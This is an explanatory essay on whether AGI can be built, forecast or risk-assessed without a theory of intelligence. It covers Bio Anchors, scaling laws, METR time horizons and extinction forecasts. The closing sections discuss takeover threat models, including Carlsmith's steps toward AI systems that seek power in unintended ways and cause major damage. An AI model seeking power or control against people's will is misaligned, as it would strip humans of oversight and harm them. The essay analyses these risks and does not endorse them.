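A toy network with one weight, w, shows the arithmetic. Its output is w times its input, and an input of 2 should give 10. If w starts at 3, the output is 6 and the squared error is 16. The slope of the error is 2 × (6 − 10) × 2 = −16, so a larger weight would reduce the error. The update rule is

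new weight = old weight − step size × slope

With a step size of 0.05, the weight moves from 3 to 3.8. The next two rounds bring it closer to the right value, 5.

| Round | Weight | Output | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 6 | 16 |
| 1 | 3.8 | 7.6 | 5.76 |
| 2 | 4.28 | 8.56 | 2.07 |
| 3 | 4.57 | 9.14 | 0.75 |

Anyone could solve this example directly, but the same rule also works for billions of weights, which nobody could choose by hand. The designers need a measure of error, a suitable network, a lot of data and computing power, and practical knowledge of details such as the step size, which they gain mostly by experiment. They do not need to know how to write poems or computer programs, or how the finished network writes them.

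Companies then train the models further by rewarding successful attempts at tasks, such as code that passes a set of tests. At this stage the designers must be able to recognise a good result, though they still don't need to know how to produce one. This requirement limits the method where people can't agree on what a good result is or can't easily check for one.

Experts did not expect next-word prediction to work so well. In 2015 Blaise Agüera y Arcas's team at Google was building it for phone keyboards. He told MIT's Poggio Lab in 2026 that he knew nobody at the time who thought this would lead to general intelligence. He and almost everyone else assumed that general intelligence would require some special added structure, and there were many theories about what that would be. He changed his mind in 2021 after talking with LaMDA, one of Google's early language models. He thinks the transformer,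 the network design behind most current language models, is well suited to training on many chips at once but has no special feature that explains intelligence, and that other designs behave similarly when they are large enough.

If he is right, engineers got from predictive text on phone keyboards to LaMDA without a theory of intelligence, and the theories they did have were misleading.

### Simple methods, complicated results

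Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, argued in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson" that researchers throughout the history of AI have tried to build their own understanding of a problem into their programs. This helps at first, he wrote, but general methods that use growing computing power eventually do better. His examples include chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. He concluded that the contents of minds are too complicated to write down, so researchers should build in only the methods that can discover them.

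Sutton's examples count against the approach that Dreyfus criticised, but people still had to invent the general methods, and some of those methods use knowledge about the problem. Image recognition networks, for example, work better when they are designed for objects that can appear anywhere in a picture. Sutton has since criticised language models because they learn from what people have written rather than from the results of their own actions.

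A small experiment from 1996 shows that someone can build a working device without understanding how it works. Adrian Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex, wanted a reprogrammable chip to tell two tones apart. He started with random circuits, tested each one, and repeatedly combined and altered the best. The final circuit used only 37 logic gates. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, writes in *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain* that the circuit behaved differently on supposedly identical chips and that some of its components were apparently affecting one another electromagnetically. Thompson did still need a clear goal and an easy way to test each circuit.

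Byrnes argues that it is much easier to understand what a part of the brain does than how it does it. For example, researchers have spent decades studying a group of about thirty nerve cells in crustaceans and still can't fully explain how it works. But its function is to produce a rhythm, which a programmer can do in one line of code. He thinks the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, also has a fairly simple function, which is to learn patterns, make predictions and choose actions that bring rewards.

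In later writing he separates a learning algorithm from the content it learns. Engineers have to write the algorithm, but no one has to understand the content, which can be enormously complicated. He therefore partly supports the building claim, since someone has to work out the right algorithm. He feels that people already vaguely understand the brain's algorithm, but he calls this feeling "not-terribly-justified" and acknowledges that many neuroscientists expect the study of the brain to take centuries.

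### What evolution shows

Evolution produced human intelligence without a designer or any understanding of intelligence. The website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares about the dangers of superhuman AI, briefly argues from this that nobody has to understand intelligence to produce it (*What makes you think people can build superhuman AI*). *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, on the same site, adds that evolution did not need a separate solution for every skill, since brains that evolved to make stone axes later designed nuclear reactors.

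This disproves the claim that understanding is always necessary, but it may not help people who want to build AGI soon, partly because evolution's search was so large. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom estimated that a computer would need to perform between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations a second to simulate, in one year, the nervous systems of all animals over a billion years of evolution. He thought such a computer would remain out of reach even if computers kept improving at their usual rate for another century.

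Engineers don't have to repeat evolution's search. Natural selection tries random changes and keeps those that help an organism reproduce, and most of what it changes has nothing to do with intelligence. Gradient descent instead calculates a useful direction in which to adjust every weight at each step. This is a good reply, but the argument then depends on evidence that gradient descent is efficient enough rather than on evolution, and that evidence has to come from the AI systems themselves.

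Carl Shulman and Bostrom examined a second problem in their 2012 paper "How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?" Suppose intelligent life evolves on one in a hundred Earth-like planets, or on only one in a trillion. In either case, everyone who asks how likely this is lives on a planet where it did evolve. Its evolution on Earth therefore may not show that it was likely, and may have required extraordinary luck.

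How much this objection matters depends on a dispute about how to reason from one's own existence. On one view, the fact that you exist favours theories that imply more observers, which would suggest that intelligence evolves easily. On a rival view, it doesn't. Shulman and Bostrom also looked for evidence less affected by the objection. Octopuses and crows can solve complicated problems, although their ancestors separated from ours long before any of these animals had large brains. Humans could have existed without clever octopuses or crows, so these animals' abilities suggest that at least some steps towards intelligence are not rare accidents. They are weak evidence about the last steps, because neither animal developed science or language like ours. Shulman and Bostrom concluded that the objection weakens the argument from evolution somewhat or not at all, depending on how the dispute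 is settled, and that other difficulties remain.

### Steam engines or alchemy

Agüera y Arcas compares today's AI to steam engines before physicists understood heat. Thomas Newcomen's engine was pumping water out of mines by 1712, but Sadi Carnot didn't publish the first theory of how efficient such engines could be until 1824, and Ludwig Boltzmann explained heat in terms of the motion of atoms later still. Builders did have some of the relevant science, however. Newcomen's engine used atmospheric pressure, which scientists had demonstrated in the previous century.

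Edward Jenner introduced vaccination decades before anyone knew that germs cause disease, whereas physicists understood nuclear fission before they built a reactor. Treating either case as the model for AI assumes an answer to whether we must understand intelligence before we can build it.

Newcomen's steam engine was inefficient, but it worked from the beginning, and later engines worked better. The alchemists never made any gold, so they could not tell from their progress with other substances how close they were. AI resembles the steam engine if writing programs and solving mathematical problems are parts of general intelligence, and alchemy if they only look like parts of it. Dreyfus could reasonably compare AI to alchemy in 1965, because programs then did little outside carefully chosen examples. The comparison is much harder to defend for systems that do a wide range of paid work, even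 if they do some of it unreliably.

Yudkowsky and Soares also call today's AI alchemy, but they mean that its developers don't understand it. They fear that it will succeed anyway. They contrast it with Deep Blue, whose programmers could explain every part of the code. They think that a real science of intelligence is possible and that people should develop it before anyone builds superhuman AI.

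### How much understanding is enough

Much of the disagreement comes from using "understanding" for several kinds of knowledge.

| What people might understand | State of knowledge in 2026 |
|---|---|
| What to train, and on what data | Good enough to keep improving the models, mostly through experiment |
| Why training produces general abilities | Partial, with no accepted theory that predicts which abilities will appear |
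| How a trained model produces a particular answer | Limited to parts of a model's behaviour |

AI in 2026 relies almost entirely on the practical knowledge in the first row. The Dartmouth proposal predicted that people would describe how a mind works and then program it, which would have required the knowledge in the last row before the machine was built. That prediction was wrong for everything language models can now do. Deutsch's version could still be right, but only about abilities that AI still lacks.

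Long-term memory is the most concrete candidate for what language models still lack. Agüera y Arcas, who thinks these models are already generally intelligent, says that making them larger has not given them long-term memory. They can hold a text as long as *The Lord of the Rings* in short-term memory, but they perform worse as that memory fills up because they don't discard instructions that have been replaced. McCarthy's 2004 list of what human-level AI needs includes the ability to revise its own concepts without a person's help. Mitchell would add common sense grounded in physical experience.

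Solving these problems may take new ideas, but that is much less than a theory of intelligence. The transformer was a new idea, and engineers adopted it because it worked. If companies fix long-term memory the same way, by trying many designs and keeping the best, the claim that we must understand intelligence before we can build it will lose one of its best remaining examples. If they spend heavily on it for years and make no progress, McCarthy's view that fundamental scientific breakthroughs have to come first will look much stronger.

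## Can the arrival of advanced AI be dated without a theory of intelligence?

Even if engineers can build AGI by trial and error, a forecaster might still need a theory of intelligence to predict when they will succeed.

In 2020, Ajeya Cotra tried to date the arrival of transformative AI without explaining how intelligence works. Her report for the funder Open Philanthropy, "Forecasting Transformative AI with Biological Anchors" (Bio Anchors), is the best test of whether this can be done. Transformative AI roughly means AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra stated her assumptions as numbers, and several years of data now show which were right.

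### From brains to a date

Cotra asked how much compute it would take to train a transformative model with the methods of 2020, and when someone would be able to afford it. Moravec had estimated only the compute needed to run a brain-like machine. Training takes far more, because the model has to work through an enormous number of examples:

training compute = operations per second × seconds per example × number of examples

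Estimates of the brain's computing power suggest how many operations a model might need to do each second. The computation needed for training also depends on how long the model must act before anyone can tell whether it did well, which might be a second for predicting a word and a year for managing a project. Suppose a brain-like model does 10¹⁶ operations a second and needs 10¹⁴ examples. Training takes 10³⁰ operations if each example lasts one second, and 10³⁵ if each lasts a day, or about 10⁵ seconds. Training GPT-3, the most advanced model of 2020, took about 10²³ operations.

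Nobody knew the right numbers, so Cotra weighted several estimates, the "anchors" of the title, by how plausible she found them. Some were based on one human brain and differed in how far ahead the model had to plan. Another counted the computation in the brains of all animals throughout evolution. Nematode worms account for so much of this total that she could ignore every other animal.

She then projected how fast effective compute would grow, which depends on how much companies spend on training, how much computing a dollar buys, and how quickly better algorithms reduce the compute needed for the same result. Comparing this growth with the weighted requirements gave a probability for each year, with a median around 2050.

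In 2022 Cotra moved her own median to 2040. A year later, Tom Davidson added a feedback loop to the model, in which AI systems speed up AI research by doing part of the work. This moved the model's median from 2053 to 2043.

### The number that was wrong

Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) describes how John Crox checked these forecasts in 2025, using Epoch AI's data and projections.

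| Growth per year | Cotra and Davidson | Epoch AI's figures |
|---|---|---|
| Compute used in training | About 2.8 times | 3.6 times |
| Algorithmic progress | 1.3 times | 3.0 times |
| Effective compute | 3.6 times | 10.7 times |

Cotra and Davidson came close on spending and chip prices, so they more or less predicted the boom in data centres. They didn't account for companies also training each model for longer. Their large mistake was to forecast algorithmic progress of 30% a year, when the actual rate was about 200%.

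Cotra had based that estimate mainly on a paper by Hernandez and Brown, who retrained image-recognition networks designed between 2012 and 2019 until each matched the accuracy of AlexNet, the best network of 2012. The compute this took halved about every 16 months, an efficiency gain of 68% a year. Cotra chose a slower rate because, she reasoned, researchers could work directly on a simple test like this one but could not yet work directly on reducing the compute needed to train transformative AI.

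The estimate of algorithmic progress in Cotra's source was therefore too low, and her adjustment made the error worse. Later research found that algorithmic progress can be ten times faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, where people have already found most of the efficiency gains. Matching AlexNet was an easy task by 2019. Cotra had warned readers about this part of the model, writing, "I have done very little research into algorithmic progress trends."

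A simplified calculation shows how much the mistake matters. Suppose AGI needs 10¹² times the effective compute of 2020, as in the example with day-long training tasks. If effective compute grows by a factor of g each year, AGI would arrive 12 / log₁₀(g) years after 2020.

| Assumption | Growth per year | Years needed | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both rates as Cotra and Davidson expected | 3.6 times | 21.6 | About 2042 |
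| Actual compute growth, expected algorithmic progress | 4.7 times | 17.9 | About 2038 |
| Expected compute growth, actual algorithmic progress | 8.3 times | 13.1 | About 2033 |
| Both rates as in Epoch AI's figures | 10.7 times | 11.7 | About 2032 |

Cotra's own date was later than 2042 because she expected growth in spending to slow and gave some weight to much larger requirements. Even so, correcting only the figure for algorithmic progress removes most of the error. When Crox put all of Epoch AI's figures into Davidson's model, the model's date for AGI was 2030.

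That date agrees with many current forecasts, but this is weak evidence that it is right, because current forecasters have watched the same trends. The calculation also implies that AI is only about halfway there, measured in orders of magnitude. Six years of growth at 10.7 times a year multiplies effective compute by about 1.5 million, or 10^6.2, out of the 10^12 needed. If AGI arrived in 2027, the estimated requirement would have been about 60,000 times too high, but the date would have been only about five years late. As in Moravec's forecasts, growth is so fast that even a very large error about the brain doesn't change the date much.

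Others had seen the weak point earlier. A blogger called Nostalgebraist noted that the model's apparent complexity hid its dependence on one or two guesses, such as the one about algorithmic progress. In 2022 Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organization Apollo Research, guessed that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra expected. He also thought the model was overconfident because it used single values for quantities that nobody knew precisely. The model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's typical forecast.

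Davidson's feedback loop is harder to check. In early 2026 Alexander thought AI had barely begun to speed up AI research. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI, so this seems to have changed. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Davidson was probably right to add the loop, but outsiders can't yet measure its strength well enough to correct his dates.

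### Compute for an unknown method

Eliezer Yudkowsky had objected to the whole approach in December 2021. He wrote his critique, "Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works", mostly as a dialogue with an imaginary representative of Open Philanthropy.

Yudkowsky argued that an estimate of compute applies only to a particular method. In his dialogue, a forecaster in about 2006 estimates how much compute AI would need from the computation that evolution used. This estimate turned out to be far too high because of gradient descent. Moravec's estimate was too low because he left out training. Yudkowsky thought that whatever method first produced AGI would likewise make Cotra's figures irrelevant. The method might include a large component that is not a neural network, so some of the quantities she estimated would not exist.

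Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run Open Philanthropy, answered that Bio Anchors roughly limits how late transformative AI could arrive but doesn't predict exactly when it will. In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, he quotes Cotra's argument that once one route to transformative AI is affordable, someone will plausibly have taken it or found a cheaper one. On this argument, an unknown method could bring the date forward but not push it back.

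Forecasting advanced AI from the scale of existing designs works only if scaling them up leads to advanced AI. Yudkowsky suspected that a GPT model scaled up to the size of a brain would mostly stop improving at around the level he expected of GPT-4, which did not yet exist. AI systems are now far better than GPT-4, but besides enlarging the 2021 design, companies used reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts at tasks, and let models reason for longer before answering. His prediction about scaling alone therefore hasn't been clearly tested.

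Karnofsky's defence also makes the report less informative than Cotra intended. She agreed that unknown methods would tend to make her dates too late. But she expected problems with data, testing and regulation to have the opposite effect, and recommended reading her results as a rough central estimate. AGI in 2030 would be consistent with 2050 as an upper limit, but would mean that 2050 was twenty years too late as a central estimate.

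### Did Cotra fit the model to a respectable date?

Yudkowsky also found it suspicious that Cotra's 2020 report had arrived at 2050, because it fit "Platt's law", a half-serious rule that people always predict AI thirty years ahead. He asked what "tunable underdetermined parameters" had let Cotra reach exactly that figure, suggesting that if an author can choose many uncertain numbers, the result may reflect what sounds reasonable to the author's colleagues.

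Cotra did have this freedom. She wrote that there was "massive room for judgment" in how much to slow algorithmic progress in her forecast, and her choice made the date later. Karnofsky acknowledged that he and Cotra tended to prefer later dates for general "burden of proof" reasons. Alexander notes that her smaller errors also made the date too late. Three independent errors would all point the same way a quarter of the time, so this is only mild evidence of bias.

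Karnofsky replied that people who used the model did not all arrive at thirty years. His own median was forty years away, and some people who had used the report gave fifteen or less. He also thought the data on old forecasts fitted Platt's law poorly. If Cotra had adjusted the numbers to get 2050, she would have had little reason to tell readers which one to distrust. She probably leaned towards caution at each step, and that can produce a respectable date even if nobody is aiming for one.

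### The argument in 2026

Alexander's essay restarted the dispute. He argued that Cotra had been right about the difficult parts, because most improvement since 2020 had come from compute and had been smooth enough to measure. Yudkowsky had expected a new method to replace deep learning, and none had. But Yudkowsky had also reasoned that AGI would come before the 2050s, because if deep learning was going to take that long, researchers would find something better first. Alexander thought this was basically right, even though deep learning turned out to be the faster route.

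Yudkowsky's defenders replied that reasoning models were the kind of change he had warned about. They produced large gains without the usual increase in training compute, and Bio Anchors has no variable for that. Alexander considered the change too small to explain the twenty-year error, because even if reasoning models delivered two years of progress at once, they would account for only two of those years.

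They disagreed more deeply about what rough estimates can do. To estimate an unknown quantity, people often multiply several guesses and hope that the errors partly cancel. If five guesses are each wrong by a factor of 2 in random directions, the typical error in the result is a factor of 2^√5, or about 4.7. That is accurate enough for a model that spans twelve powers of ten. But the method fails if one of the guesses has no connection to the answer. One critic thought Cotra's estimate failed in this way, because the computation inside nematodes has no bearing on what engineers need. Alexander answered that the highest and lowest anchors cancel out, and that keeping only the most plausible one, a human brain that plans over hours to days, barely changes the result.

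One argument on Yudkowsky's side was that only accuracy matters, so a 169-page report deserves no credit for its equations. By that standard he did better. Karnofsky had inferred from the dialogue that Yudkowsky's median was between 2025 and 2040, and most forecasts have since moved into that range. But this is a single comparison, and AGI has not arrived to settle it. The dialogue also contains no numbers that someone could have corrected as data came in. Crox could find and correct Cotra's mistake, which matters more than who came closer when deciding whether people can date AI without a theory of intelligence.

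### What scaling laws predict

Bio Anchors assumes that training with more compute keeps producing better models. The main evidence for this is scaling laws, which Jared Kaplan and colleagues described for language models in 2020. They found that a model's average error at predicting the next word falls steadily as compute (C) grows:

error = a × C^(−b)

The constants a and b come from fitting the formula to smaller models. If b is 0.05, for example, each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the error by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89. Sarma and colleagues note that such laws have held over several powers of ten. A company can therefore estimate a large model's error before paying to train it.

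The formula cannot be used to predict what the model will be able to do. Suppose a problem has ten steps and a model must get them all right. If it gets each step right 70% of the time, it solves 3% of such problems. At 80% it solves 11%, at 90% it solves 35%, and at 95% it solves 60%. Smooth improvement on each step can therefore look like a sudden new ability. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Rylan Schaeffer and others, who found that many apparent jumps in ability disappeared when they scored models more finely.

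Scaling laws also depend on having enough training data. By one estimate, companies will use up high-quality public text between 2026 and 2032, and it is unclear how well text written by AI can replace it. Even if the laws hold indefinitely, nobody knows how low the error must fall for a model to count as AGI. Sarma and colleagues rate the continuation of scaling laws as a signal of only medium robustness.

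### METR's time horizons

METR's chart of time horizons is closer to what people want to know, since it concerns work that a person would otherwise do. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has AI systems attempt the same tasks. For each system it fits a curve that relates the chance of success, p, to the time t that people need:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

At a 50% chance of success, the left side is zero, so the time horizon is 2^(α/β). If α is 6, β is 1 and time is in minutes, the horizon is 64 minutes. The same system would have a 27% chance of completing a task that takes people 128 minutes.

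In January 2026 METR (2026) published new estimates using 228 tasks. How fast the horizon has grown depends on where the trend starts.

| Period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |

METR updated the chart in November 2026 in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) puts the doubling time on the earlier chart at four months and reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially.

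The growth rate has held up fairly well in reanalyses of the same data. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in the figures for how long tasks take people. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. *BRIDGE* (2026) estimates task lengths without timing people and also finds a doubling time of about six months.

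Changing the tasks or the conditions has a larger effect. When METR revised its tasks, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. *Think Fast* (2026) covers a wider range of subjects and tests models that can't write out their reasoning. Their horizons double every 373 days.

### Turning the chart into a date

Someone might use the chart to predict when AI will manage tasks that take a person a month, or about 167 working hours. METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at 12 hours. Reaching 167 hours would take 3.8 more doublings, which would happen by early 2028 at the rate since 2019, by mid-2027 at the rate since 2023, and by January 2027 at the rate since 2024.

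The starting point is also uncertain. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that METR's estimate for this model ranged from 5 to 66 hours because the model could already do some of the hardest tasks. At the middle rate, starting from 5 hours puts the date in late 2027, and starting from 66 hours puts it in the summer of 2026. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warned in May 2026 that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR had also timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and used estimates for the rest.

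Equal steps on the chart may not be equally difficult either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The paper doesn't dispute that growth has been exponential, but describes this as "entirely empirical", since METR's method doesn't require growth to be exponential.

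The larger problem is that the tasks have clear instructions and a computer can score them, whereas much real work involves other people and goals that change along the way. METR compares its timings to those of a new hire or freelancer who doesn't know the project. In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin argues that the tasks are so artificial, and the people METR timed so few and unrepresentative, that the chart provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace office workers.

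Data from AI companies partly support him. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), by the writer Ramez Naam, collects figures on how well AI does the tasks that staff give it. At Google, AI succeeded 80% of the time on tasks that take a person about 9 minutes. At OpenAI, the figure was about 16 minutes after Naam allowed for unclear instructions and faulty tools. Horizons estimated from benchmark scores were 41 and 33 times as long, respectively.

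If AI's performance on real work improved as fast as its performance on the benchmark, the factor of 41 would amount to a lag of only just under two years (about 5.4 doublings at 131 days each). But Naam found that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the benchmark trend implied. If that continues, a date taken from the chart will be too early by a growing margin. However, this record covers only five months at one company, and staff may have given the AI harder tasks as it improved.

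METR's November update included tasks that require judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. So the chart can be used to estimate a reasonable date for an AI system that completes month-long software tasks with clear goals, but it is much weaker evidence about when AI will choose which projects are worth doing.

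### Can anyone know the date?

Some writers think no trend could give a date for AGI. In a 2017 essay, "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence", Yudkowsky argued that AGI could be close without any sign that everyone would recognise. Even the inventors of a technology can misjudge how near it is. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that people would not fly for fifty years, but the two of them flew in 1903. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi thought a nuclear chain reaction in uranium was probably impossible, three years before he produced one.

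These examples show that a person's sense of how far away a technology is can be badly wrong, though Yudkowsky picked cases where it was. Neither man was extrapolating from a measured trend. Both thought success was further away than it was, so the examples don't support the view that AGI must be distant because nobody can predict when it will arrive.

The essay "Against AGI Timelines" argues more generally, from the history of technology, that people can't predict when such inventions will arrive. Early spaceflight engineers foresaw some designs accurately, but they also produced many that nobody built, and they could not have known which designs would succeed. The essay considers the arguments for distant dates as weak as those for near ones. One reader agreed with most of this but thought it was still reasonable to give probabilities. The reader also pointed out that there is no default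 date, so someone who expects AGI within ten years isn't automatically more overconfident than someone who expects it later.

That reply is right that a person who has no idea when AGI will arrive should spread the probability over many years, including the next few. Alexander complains that critics of Bio Anchors often showed that the model might be wrong, but went on believing that nothing unusual would happen soon.

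Sarma and colleagues suggest that the study of AGI may be "pre-paradigmatic", the philosopher Thomas Kuhn's term for a field whose members don't agree on what counts as evidence. Two researchers can see the same benchmark score and disagree about whether it shows progress towards general intelligence or only skill at tests, and more scores of the same kind won't settle the disagreement. Sarma and colleagues think forecasting is still useful in such a field if people state exactly what they are predicting and track several abilities separately.

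### When a trend is enough

People have made good predictions without theories. Babylonian astronomers predicted eclipses from an 18-year cycle, long before anyone had a theory of gravity. They could do this because they had records of many earlier ones. There are no earlier AGIs to study, so a forecaster has to predict some other quantity and then judge how much of it AGI requires.

Extrapolating trends often works. Cotra's forecasts of spending and chip prices were close, and a company can predict the error of its next model. Trends are most reliable over short periods and when the forecaster knows what keeps them going. Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, lasted for decades partly because chip companies planned around it and feared falling behind.

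The trend in AI depends heavily on money. Training compute that grows 3.6-fold a year grows 600-fold in five years, and cheaper chips offset only part of the added cost. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate that algorithmic progress accounts for 46% of the growth in time horizons and compute for the rest. On that estimate, if compute stopped growing and algorithmic progress continued unchanged, a time-horizon doubling time of 131 days would lengthen to about 285 days. But algorithmic progress would probably slow too, since researchers need compute for experiments.

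Forecasters who know what drives a trend can predict a slowdown before it appears in the data. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, attributes much of the recent acceleration to companies spending a growing share of their compute on reinforcement learning. If that share started at 1%, it could grow a hundredfold at most, so the post predicts slower growth in 2026 or 2027. Forecasters could not have predicted this from the chart alone because, as METR notes, the early part of an S-shaped curve looks like exponential growth, and small differences in the data lead to very different estimates of where it will level off.

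The second part, judging how much AGI requires, is where a theory of intelligence would help most. Fast growth partly makes up for not having one. When Kokotajlo cut the time horizon he thought necessary for automating coding from three years to one, the difference was 1.6 doublings, or about seven months at 131 days per doubling. So people who agree that current methods lead to AGI can give a useful range of dates without a theory. If AGI also needs an ability that these methods don't improve, their range could be wrong by decades, and they couldn't tell from the compute figures.

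## Can an AI takeover be predicted without a theory of intelligence?

In a 1972 survey, Donald Michie asked computer scientists when they expected advanced AI and how they rated the risk that intelligent machines would ultimately take over human affairs. About half of those who answered called the risk "negligible", most of the rest called it "substantial", and a few called it "overwhelming" (Michie, 1973, *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*).

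Michie's article doesn't define a takeover or give a deadline for one, so people who gave different answers may have had different events in mind. He thought there was no objective basis for predicting the progress of machine intelligence or its effect on society, and that for the time being one could only "record samples of subjective opinion". If nobody can foresee what advanced AI would do without a theory of intelligence, forecasters can still only record opinions.

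### Estimates of extinction

Forecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, who underestimated near-term AI progress, also estimated the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe or human extinction. Hadshar gives their median estimates. Here, a catastrophe means the death of more than 10% of all people within five years, and extinction means that fewer than 5,000 people remain alive.

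| Disaster caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

A takeover, in which AI systems gain lasting control over human affairs against people's will, is different from both events. Some of the arguments for low estimates apply only to extinction. For example, forecasters pointed out that millions of people live in very remote places, and that an AI would have little reason to make the great effort needed to kill them. An AI that left those people alone but controlled everything else would still have taken over.

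Part of the gap between the groups comes from their different views about when AGI will arrive. In a survey after the tournament, the superforecasters who replied had put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.225%, and the experts had put it at 2%, about nine times as high. When asked to assume AGI by 2070, the superforecasters gave 1% and the experts gave 6%. On the same assumption, the superforecasters put the risk of extinction by 2200 at 3% and the experts put it at 7%, only a little over twice as high. This comparison is rough because the wording of the questions also changed.

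The estimates also depend on who took part. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* quoted figures showing that 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meeting of effective altruists, a movement that has long worried about AI. Another reader noted that members of the public gave estimates about a million times lower when asked for odds, such as 1 in 1,000, than when asked for percentages. An employee of the institute replied that the wording probably affected the tournament's participants less, but had no data on how much less.

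Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* discusses the problem that nobody can collect a prize for correctly predicting human extinction. For dates after 2030, the organisers instead rewarded participants for predicting what the others would say. Those who did this best gave lower risks. The top fifth of superforecasters put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.088%, and the top fifth of AI experts, only five people, put it at 0.24%. The superforecasters' advantage came from predicting one another. They are a small community whose members often discuss forecasts, so this skill may have little to do with predicting what AI will do.

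Newer estimates depend heavily on the speed of AI progress. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel gave a 2% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 if progress is slow up to 2030. They gave a 10% chance if AI can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by 2030 (*Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, 2026). Panel members explained that faster progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt.

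### Why the groups disagree

In the spring of 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. They spent eight weeks reading, arguing and looking for the source of their disagreement. Both groups estimated the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The worried group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%.

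The sceptics and the worried group could summarise each other's arguments well, and both gave about a 90% chance that AI would surpass people in most economically relevant mental work by 2100. But the sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from what happened when a more intelligent species appeared. Humans spread to most continents, and many of the large mammals there died out.

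The worried group was also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith made one of these, and Hadshar lists his probabilities for its first four steps, each assuming the ones before it:

1. By 2070, it is possible and affordable to build AI that can plan and act strategically (65%).
2. There are strong incentives to build and use it (80%).
3. It is much harder to build systems that never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive (40%).
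4. Some of the systems in use seek power and cause over a trillion dollars of damage (65%).

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 ≈ 0.14

Making every step 15 percentage points less likely lowers the result from 14% to 4%, and making every step 15 points more likely raises it to 33%. Someone who doubts that people can estimate such steps to within 15 points will therefore learn little from the result, but writing out the steps lets critics identify which step they reject.

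In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest another reason so few people in the original tournament changed their minds: people look for evidence that confirms their views when there is little risk of an embarrassing result soon. Participants who were strongly worried about AI made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was.

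Over a longer period, the two groups in the 2023 project were much closer. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a huge fall in population or widespread misery within the next thousand years. Both groups were also asked when AI would displace humans as the main force that determines the future. The worried group's median was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. Of all these questions, this one is the closest to a takeover forecast, although it would also count AI systems that people had willingly put in charge. The sceptics evidently expected humans to lose control eventually, but to have about four more centuries to prepare than the worried group expected.

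### Predicting the outcome without the path

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that the outcome of building superhuman AI is easier to predict than when or how it will come about. Quirk's *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?* quotes two of their examples. A person who buys one lottery ticket can be almost certain of losing without knowing which numbers will win. An ice cube in hot water will melt, even though nobody can work out where each molecule will go.

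The book includes a fictional story in which AI kills everyone. In *Resources for Part II*, on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares say the story is not a prediction. Each event in it may be plausible, but the chance of that exact sequence is tiny. They think most other sequences end just as badly.

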